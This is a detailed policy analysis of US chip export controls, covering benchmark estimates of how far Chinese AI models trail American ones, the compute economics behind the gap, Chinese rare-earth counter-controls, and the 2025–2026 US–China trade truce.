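The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, publishes the most detailed measurements. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, using the formula

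probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then looks for an American model of similar ability and counts the months between the two releases. V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model tested, scored 1,260. Each 400-point increase means ten times better odds of solving a task, so if V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

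DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests, as scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrate. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model in June.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another programming language (not public) | 43.8% | 41.7% | 78.0% |
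| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges | 32% | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 73.6% | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 90.4% | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 97.1% | 98.6% | 100% |

The Chinese models come close to the American ones on well-known public tests, where every good model scores near the maximum, but fall far behind on the hacking challenges and on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train for it. CAISI has a stake in the results because it belongs to the department that administers the controls. But it chose its benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

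CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which implies a gap of six months. In hacking, it resembled Claude Opus 4.6, which is only four months older than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 and V4 score almost the same on everything in the table except hacking, so the smaller gap may not mean that Chinese models have been catching up rapidly since V4. Small differences in score can evidently move the estimate by a couple of months.

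Epoch AI, an independent research group that also combines many benchmarks into one scale, has found an average lag of seven months, TIME reports, which is similar to the government agency's estimate. Both organizations compare released models, so their estimates miss any lead that American developers have in unreleased ones.

Some widely quoted figures give the performance gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. Such percentages mean little unless the test is specified, since V4's score is about 5% below GPT-5.5's on GPQA-Diamond but 44% below it on PortBench.

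Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows the same pattern. On 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, calls its scores exceptionally strong but finds the model brittle in a way that suggests Moonshot tuned it for benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but government tests support his assessment, at least on hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the leading American models.

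### What a shortage of computing power should cost

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls threefold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power then has to wait until the requirement has fallen tenfold:

delay = log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

The sevenfold difference between the American and Chinese totals would correspond to a delay of 1.8 years, but the measured gap is only about a third of that.

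Part of the reason is that the calculation assumes the follower's computing power does not grow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the computing power of a Chinese developer's training runs grows at that rate while the requirement falls threefold a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 7.5 each year. A tenfold gap then takes about 14 months to close, and a sevenfold gap about 12.

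National totals also exaggerate the difference between the best models. Most AI chips serve customers or run experiments, and a developer that is short of chips can put a larger share of them into one flagship model. At a growth rate of 7.5 times a year, an eight-month gap corresponds to a deficit of slightly less than fourfold. That is plausible for the largest training runs even if the national totals differ by a factor of seven.

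By the same arithmetic, if the controls halved China's computing power, they delayed its models by about eight months at the slower rate and four at the faster one. Since the method predicts a larger total gap than anyone has measured, it probably also overstates the delay the controls caused. A few months is therefore a more reasonable estimate than zero or several years, but it depends on the assumed halving, which might be far from the true figure.

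### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

Both sides cite DeepSeek, which released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. Five months earlier, the American company Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar quality. Its training took about 31 million chip-hours on H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H800s. DeepSeek later said it had used 512 H800s for R1's additional training. Critics of the controls took these figures as proof that a good engineering team could get around a chip shortage.

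The dates weaken that conclusion. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and DeepSeek was still free to use its H800s in late 2024. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule failed to keep capable training chips out of China. BIS had reached the same view more than a year before V3 appeared. But V3 can't show what DeepSeek would have achieved with only the chips BIS allowed after October 2023.

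DeepSeek also had more than 2,048 chips. The company's technical report says its figures leave out earlier research and experiments. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, a mixture of H800s, H20s and H100s. The H20s were legal at the time, but Nvidia could never sell H100s to China without a licence.

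Supporters of the controls fairly point out that DeepSeek relied on legal purchases and a badly drawn rule, but its final training run used about 2,000 chips and produced a model close to the frontier. No export control can reliably stop a determined company from getting a few thousand chips. If a small cluster is enough for each new generation of models, controls will delay the best Chinese developers only slightly.

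DeepSeek's later record gives some support to the view that the controls have held back Chinese AI. R1 came about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely known reasoning model, while CAISI found V4 eight months behind. One would expect the delay to grow if the stricter rules of 2023 took time to have an effect. But this evidence is weak because it compares one company at two points in time, using a different measure each time.

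### Other explanations for the small gap

**Efficient training.** Many recent Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the model into many parts and runs only a few of them for each word fragment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses about 104 billion at a time. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that K3's main training run took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it trained K3 on, so the estimate uses the figure from another Chinese model.

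Efficiency alone can't explain why the gap stays small. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much of their work, so an American competitor with seven times the hardware can use the same methods to save computation. Efficiency helps a follower more than a leader only if the leader wastes computing power or gets less from each additional chip.

The controls may have encouraged efficiency. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, find that after 2022 Chinese researchers turned relatively more towards compressing models, running them cheaply and adapting them with little computation. If the controls caused this shift, they offset part of their own effect. But ChatGPT was released at almost the same time, and any company that wanted to offer something similar had reason to cut costs.

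DeepSeek's report on R1 shows how much a model can gain from distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. The company trained one copy of a model with 32 billion parameters by trial and error, and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The first copy solved 47% of the problems in a school mathematics competition, and the second solved 73%.

Chinese developers have distilled American models. Reuters reported in November 2026 that measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation had slowed Chinese AI development (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot has since started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

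If distillation matters a lot, the gap partly reflects how long it takes to copy a released model and depends less on chips. Distillation would also explain some of the unevenness in Chinese models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for K3's weakness in hacking. This may be because American models refuse many requests to write attacks, which leaves a copier with few examples to learn from. Distillation can cheaply bring a developer close to the frontier, but it is unlikely to put them ahead.

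Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their leading models, so they can build on one another's work. This could save more computing power than it seems to. Cunningham says the final training run may be a fifth or less of what a developer spends on a model, and that much of the rest goes to smaller trials of designs and data. When DeepSeek publishes a design that works, Moonshot can skip some of those trials.

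Jin and colleagues argue that the controls made open models more valuable in China, because nobody abroad can cut off a model that users run on their own machines. They measured how often developers copied public software projects related to language models to work on them. Around major American policy events, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for Chinese developers and by 0.012 for Americans. This is consistent with their argument, but the rise could also have happened because China's AI industry was growing quickly for other reasons. Chinese policy had encouraged open collaboration since at least 2015, seven years before the chip controls.

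**Stockpiles and other sources of chips.** Chinese companies bought large numbers of A100s, H800s and H20s while they were legal, and later added smuggled and rented ones. These chips delayed the effect of the controls. If worldwide sales grow 2.5 times a year, a stockpile equal to one year's purchases in 2023 would equal only 6% of a year's purchases in 2026.

The best policy depends on why Chinese developers kept up. If they had more chips than the controls were supposed to allow, better enforcement should widen the gap. If they copied American models, blocking distillation would do more than another chip rule. If they simply need fewer chips, there is a limit to what either measure can achieve.

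### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In July 2026 someone leaked about four hours of his answers to investors' questions. According to the transcript, DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

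Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for running a finished model, but he puts it at eight or ten to one for training frontier models. At those ratios, DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would do the training work of 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

The complaints became more specific in November 2026, after BIS restricted rented computing power. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It now hopes to finish training by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

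Bigger companies are affected too. Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud growth to slow and not return to its previous pace until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes developers as simultaneously losing several methods they had relied on.

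This testimony is good evidence that developers want more chips, but weaker evidence of how much the shortage delays them, because a company that misses a deadline may prefer to blame US export controls. The details about Moonshot and Z.ai come from anonymous sources. Moonshot's estimate also assumes that it would lose all its overseas computing power, but the rule lets foreign data centres rent smaller amounts to Chinese companies.

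The restrictions on distillation and on rented chips also arrived together, so the delays can't show which matters more. Z.ai is a partial exception, because one of the sources said that safeguards against distillation had already contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. The chip rule took effect only on 19 November, too late to explain why a model due that month was so far from ready. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, both sides will probably cite that as evidence about chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months, hardly more than CAISI measured for V4.

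Developers can fall back on Chinese chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham finds the claim technically feasible, though he notes that LongCat performs below the leading models and that nobody outside Meituan can check how smoothly the training went. He estimates that a training run the size of K3's would take about 49 days (with a range from 33 to 146) on 50,000 of Huawei's newest Ascend chips, and about five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s.

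That makes a K3-sized model possible without any Nvidia chips, but Cunningham estimates that a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 of the Ascends for much of a year to cover experiments as well as the final run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them. The controls therefore look more likely to make Chinese models late and expensive than to stop developers from building them.

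### Does the delay matter?

A lead of a few months matters most when a country can use a new ability before others catch up, and hacking is the clearest case. In the joint British and American tests, the best American models gained full control of the target software in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Defenders with access to the better models could use the lead to find and repair weaknesses.

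The head start is short, however. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. Since Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights, a delay to Chinese models also delays criminals and governments elsewhere who would use them. How much the delay helps depends on how quickly organisations repair their software, and many take longer than eight months.

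#### Using models on a large scale

The controls probably have a larger effect on how much AI China can use than on how good its best model is. If two countries had equally good models but one had seven times the computing power, that country could run about seven times as many copies. Comparisons of the best models don't measure this difference.

AI agents make the difference matter more, because an agent working on a long task may generate thousands of times as much text as a chatbot answering a question. A company short of chips has to ration agents rather than give every programmer several. Alibaba's forecast of slower cloud growth is what one would expect from a chip shortage, though one company's forecast can't show how much the wider economy loses.

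China can relieve some of the pressure with its own chips, since they compare better with Nvidia's in inference than in training. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion word fragments a day if they mostly ran its smaller V4 Flash model, and that demand for its paid services is 3 to 10 trillion. The Huawei chips could therefore probably meet DeepSeek's current demand, but with little room for rapid growth or wide use of its larger model. China also has plenty of electricity. TIME notes that it has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, so it could put extra chips to use quickly.

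Releasing models openly gives Chinese companies another way to reach users without owning more chips. Anyone can run these models on unrestricted hardware outside China, as CAISI did when it tested V4 on rented H200s and B200s. Jin and colleagues find that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at similar rates. The controls can limit AI services inside China but do little to limit the spread of Chinese models abroad. A company earns less when others run its models without paying it, so open release helps its influence more than its finances.

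#### Military use

Military advantage is the main official reason for the controls and the hardest to test, because armed forces don't publish what their systems can do or what they lack. The little public evidence mostly concerns small purchases and prototypes. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs. This shows that Chinese military buyers wanted American chips and could get them. It also suggests that cutting them off is difficult, because resellers can fill an order of about a hundred chips far more easily than a very large one.

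Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool. At 16-bit precision, a model of that size takes up about 26 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single A100, so no realistic limit on the number of chips in China would prevent the army from running it. Many weapons need even less computing power, since a drone can't rely on a connection to a data centre and has to recognise its target with a small chip on board.

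Other military work could need far more computing power, for example running thousands of AI agents to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, analysing large volumes of satellite images, or simulating weapons. A national shortage could slow these projects, though probably less than civilian ones if the government supplies its military laboratories first.

There is no good public evidence that the controls have delayed a particular Chinese weapon or military AI system. They may still have had a military effect, because a cancelled project or a slower simulation would normally remain secret. American intelligence agencies may know more than they have published. Without such public evidence, the argument that the controls have slowed China's military is an inference from the delay in civilian AI, which is itself only estimated, at a few months.

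## Costs to exporters, Chinese counter-controls and bargaining

The controls may have caused delays in China, but they have also cost American and allied companies sales. China has added to those costs by restricting exports of materials that the companies need. Since 2025 the American and Chinese governments have each suspended some of their restrictions in return for the other doing the same.

### What American suppliers lost

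In the Federal Reserve Bank of New York study *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) tracked American companies after BIS restricted one of their Chinese customers. They matched every Chinese addition to the Entity List and two smaller BIS lists with a commercial database of suppliers and customers.

One share-price analysis covers 250 export-control listings between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 American suppliers. The researchers estimated how each supplier's shares normally moved with the market and treated any further change as the effect of the listing. On this measure, the shares lost an average of 2.5% over the 20 days after a listing, or $857 million per company. The total across the 156 suppliers was about $130 billion.

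They also compared the suppliers with similar-sized American companies in the same industries that sold to China but not to listed customers. Over the three years after a listing, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to these companies. The suppliers also became 50 to 75% more likely to drop Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably because they feared that those customers would resell the goods or be listed themselves. They didn't make up for the losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers and seem to have bought more from the foreign ones they already had.

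The $130 billion is a fall in market value, which reflects the losses investors expected over all future years, not an annual cost. The estimated losses of revenue and employment may be somewhat too large, because they leave out 17 suppliers whose shares reacted more strongly to a later listing of the same customer than to the first. Excluding them favours cases where the first listing hurt, though Crosignani and colleagues say that including them gives similar but noisier results. A bigger limitation for judging the chip controls is that nearly all the data come from before October 2022 and concern restrictions on named buyers.

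### Why research spending rose anyway

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a group of leading American and allied chip companies. It used their statements to investors to decide which the controls had affected. In the two years after October 2022, the affected companies spent 68% more on research and development than in the two years before, while the others spent 27% more. After BIS listed Huawei in 2019, research spending had risen by about 30% in both groups.

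These results are consistent with the New York Fed study. A company can lose profits in China and still expand its research if sales elsewhere are growing fast enough, and Crosignani and colleagues themselves found no significant fall in capital spending. One explanation, offered by CSIS, is that the 2022 controls mostly affected companies selling to AI data centres, which gained most from the boom that followed ChatGPT. TSMC also couldn't make enough advanced chips to meet demand, so Nvidia could sell American customers much of what it would otherwise have sold to China. A supplier of ordinary telecoms parts didn't have other buyers waiting when it lost Huawei as a customer.

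The CSIS study therefore shows that research budgets held up under the controls during a boom, but it can't show how large they would have been without the controls. Its average gives every company equal weight, so one company growing as fast as Nvidia can considerably raise the figure for a small group. Two years is also a short time in which to detect harm. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that American firms could become less competitive over time as they lose market share in China and the research money it brings.

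*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that wants fewer chip controls, modelled a worst case in which all American chip sales to China end, including sales of ordinary chips that the controls leave alone. It estimated a loss of $77 billion in the first year. Companies in South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion of that, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. If this is roughly right, most of the lost business would go to countries whose governments could in principle impose the same controls.

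### Company accounts in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia earned $17.1 billion in China, including Hong Kong, in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its revenue. The company said that the licence requirement for its H20 chip stopped $2.5 billion of sales in the quarter to April 2025 and about $8 billion in the next quarter. Together, the lost sales were about a tenth of what it would otherwise have sold in those six months. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed sales to China contributed very little to Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which had still grown to about $109 billion, nearly as much as in the whole year to January 2025.

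ASML's total revenue, including servicing, rose from €28.3 billion in 2024 to €32.7 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the company forecast revenue of €34 billion to €39 billion for the year, even though it expected China's share to fall from 36% in 2024 to about 20%. Part of that fall was bound to happen, because Chinese fabs had been stockpiling machines.

The American toolmakers also grew while becoming less dependent on China:

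| Company and financial year | Revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, to October 2024 | $27.2 billion | 37% |
| Applied Materials, to October 2025 | $28.4 billion | 30% |
| Lam Research, to June 2024 | $14.9 billion | 42% |
| Lam Research, to June 2025 | $18.4 billion | 34% |

Lam Research's sales to China were about $6.3 billion in both years, so China's share of its revenue fell only because customers elsewhere bought more. Applied Materials' sales to China fell by about $1.5 billion. Applied had estimated that the latest American rules would cost it about $400 million in 2025, so the controls probably explain only part of the drop. In the quarter to January 2026, its revenue was $7.0 billion, with about 30% still coming from China.

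So far the controls have slowed these companies' growth, but none of them has shrunk. The same lost sales would hurt them much more if spending on AI data centres fell.

### How China built matching powers

In 2010, during a dispute between China and Japan over islands, Japanese traders reported that rare earth shipments from China had stopped. Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Since 2020 it has written laws that let it impose such restrictions openly.

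China's commerce ministry created the Unreliable Entity List in September 2020 for foreign companies that harm China's interests or cut off Chinese customers for non-commercial reasons. China added 11 American companies in April 2025. The listing barred them from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). In October 2025 China listed TechInsights, the research firm that had found TSMC's dies inside Huawei's AI chips.

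China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, gives Beijing broad power over unlisted items and lets it take reciprocal measures against any country that "abuses" export controls to harm China. The State Council's dual-use regulation, issued in October 2024 and in force from 1 December, added a single licensing system and a watch list of buyers. It also let the commerce ministry control foreign-made goods that contain certain Chinese items or are made with certain Chinese technology, which gave China its own versions of the American de minimis rule and Foreign Direct Product Rule.

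Beijing used these powers mainly on minerals. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium, which is used in radar and power chips, and germanium, which is used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and some very hard materials. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cut American output by $3.4 billion, which is small for the whole economy but a serious problem for the few companies that need the metals.

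Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, gave Beijing much more leverage. China refines over 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of them, whatever the destination. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a client alert from Wiley Rein, lists the seven as samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, and says the controls also covered permanent magnets. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep a magnet working at high temperatures in a car motor or a missile. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week that May because it lacked magnets.

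China's rare-earth chokepoint works faster than the American ones, because a car factory stops within weeks of running out of magnets, while a fab can use its existing machines for years. It may also be easier to break. After the 2010 dispute, high prices brought new mines into production outside China, and China's share of world mining fell from about 97% to about 70%. Replacing China's refining is harder, especially for dysprosium and terbium, but far simpler than building an EUV machine. Wolf's objection to unilateral controls also applies to China, because each cutoff gives its customers more reason to pay for an alternative.

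### The exchange of autumn 2025

BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 to stop listed companies from buying through firms in which they owned half or more. According to *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, BIS modelled it on the Treasury's sanctions rule, which adds together the stakes of different listed owners. If one listed company owned 30% of a factory and another owned 25%, the factory would be covered. It would also be covered if a listed company owned 60% of a holding company that owned half of the factory, although the listed company's effective stake would be only 30%.

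The rule made evasion harder but also forced exporters to investigate the owners of thousands of customers. Applied Materials estimated it would lose $600 million of sales in its 2026 financial year, about 2% of revenue.

US export controls affected companies in allied countries. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia on 30 September, citing bad management and the risk of losing technology. Dutch court documents show that American officials had warned in June that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to be replaced if the company wanted an exemption from the controls. China responded to the Dutch move by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short.

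On 9 October China announced its widest rare-earth controls so far. They added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, as well as processing equipment, battery materials and industrial diamonds. For the first time they covered foreign-made goods. From 1 December, a Japanese company would have needed Beijing's permission to sell certain magnets to a German customer if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The American de minimis threshold for goods going to China is 25%.

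Other parts copied the American system more closely. China would normally refuse licences to subsidiaries at least half-owned by listed buyers. It would decide case by case on licences for use in logic chips of 14 nanometres or below and memory of 256 layers or more, a rule much like the October 2022 end-use rule BIS applies to Chinese fabs.

President Trump replied the next day. According to China Daily, the White House threatened an extra 100% tariff and export controls on all critical American software from November. China's commerce ministry blamed Washington for the escalation, pointing to a series of American measures in the 20 days after trade talks in Madrid. The Affiliates Rule did come nine days before China's announcement, but it probably affected the timing of China's controls more than the decision to impose them. Nine days is very little time to write such detailed regulations,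 and Beijing had had the legal power to control foreign-made goods since the previous December.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to ease trade restrictions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American version of the terms. China would suspend the October controls worldwide, issue general licences for rare earths and other minerals, help to restore Nexperia's exports, buy American soybeans and restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, about six weeks after it took effect. It would also cut its fentanyl tariff by 10 percentage points and suspend port charges on Chinese ships. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States also dropped the 100% tariff.

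### When the year ran out

On 9 November 2026, BIS and China's commerce ministry each published a two-month extension of the suspensions, which were due to lapse that month. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had announced an extension when Xi arrived in Washington in September (Hunnicutt, 2026, *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi*). China's other restrictions had different end dates, and some had never been part of the truce.

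| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| April 2025 listings of American companies: 11 as unreliable entities, 16 on the export control list | Suspended until 10 January 2027, but Chinese companies still have to apply to deal with them |
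| October 2025 rare-earth controls, including those on foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the military ban remains. China has therefore kept the restrictions that matter most to American weapons makers, and the United States has kept its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

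### Can a government trade away a security control?

Critics of the Busan deal argue that a security control loses credibility once a government trades it for commercial concessions. BIS had said the Affiliates Rule would close a dangerous loophole, which was as open in November as it had been in September. Either Washington gave up some security for soybean sales and the rest of the package, or the rule was unnecessary and exporters had little reason to bear its costs. Beijing may also have learned that retaliation works, since Washington had already given up its controls on chip design software that July to get rare-earth magnets.

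The case for bargaining is stronger than this suggests, because rare earths also matter for defense. American companies need them to make missiles and fighter jets, and the October controls would have given Beijing a say over trade in magnets between third countries. A president could reasonably decide that avoiding those controls was worth more to national security than restricting some subsidiaries for a year. Governments make similar exchanges in arms control treaties, where each gives up weapons it would rather keep. The suspension also gave the United States time to develop other suppliers. The Pentagon had agreed in July 2025 to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and to guarantee it a minimum price.

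A government that uses a control to change another government's behaviour has to be willing to lift it. China would have no reason to license magnet exports if Washington kept its restrictions regardless. The case for lifting controls is weaker when they are meant to deny a capability, because a machine delivered during a suspension stays in the fab after the control returns. The Affiliates Rule is meant to deny a capability, and by 10 January 2027 the subsidiaries of listed companies will have had 14 months to buy equipment that it would have restricted.

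#### What the 2026 meetings produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and the results show how difficult it is to secure full concessions in return for suspending a control. After the Busan deal, the White House had said that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed mineral controls. When the leaders met in Beijing in May, the United States said in its fact sheet only that China would "address US concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. S&P Global (2026) noted that Beijing's follow-up statements didn't mention a rare-earth deal. China maintained that its controls were lawful and that it reviewed applications for civilian use, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win* interpreted the new American wording as a tacit admission that the Chinese licensing system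 would stay.

Holland and Brunnstrom (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* that the September summit in Washington extended the truce but brought no big public breakthrough. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of that meeting mentioned neither rare earths nor chip controls. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war. It quoted Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, as saying that Beijing has learned not to fulfil its side of a promise "all at once". China did suspend the October controls and their extension to foreign-made goods, which would have affected manufacturers around the world, so Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, went too far in concluding that strategically the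 United States had "gained nothing".

#### Did bargaining weaken the other controls?

If the Busan deal had made all American controls negotiable, Washington should have found it hard to add new ones during the truce, and there is some evidence that it did. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the administration had shelved several technology restrictions ahead of a planned summit with Xi, including a ban on China Telecom's American operations. Officials were evidently holding back security measures to protect the talks, although these measures weren't export controls.

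The November 2026 rule on rented computing power took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and it seriously restricted Chinese AI companies. China threatened retaliation against such measures, but five days later it extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban, as Wang (2026) reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items*. Beijing therefore did not have a veto over new chip controls, at least while it still wanted the truce. American politics may explain the timing better than any change in negotiating strategy, because Congress was pressing for tougher controls and Jensen Huang had just resigned from Nvidia.

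The deal may have done more damage among allies, whose companies Washington asks to give up sales for security. A Dutch minister can now point out that Washington suspended one of its own controls in a trade deal. But there is little sign that this has changed allies' behavior, and the Dutch objections to the MATCH Act are mainly about sovereignty.

Bargaining over a control does not necessarily destroy its credibility, but the way Washington bargained had a drawback. Exchanging the Affiliates Rule for the October rare-earth controls would have been easy to defend, since each government would have lifted a restriction that threatened the other's security. But the White House included tariffs and soybeans in the same package, so outsiders could not tell what it had accepted in return for the rule.

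A long suspension also makes the rule harder to bring back. Exporters have little reason to keep paying for ownership checks that the law doesn't require, and China could respond to the rule's return by restoring its own controls. Both governments must decide again whether to restore their measures on 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne reports they are expected to discuss another extension at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
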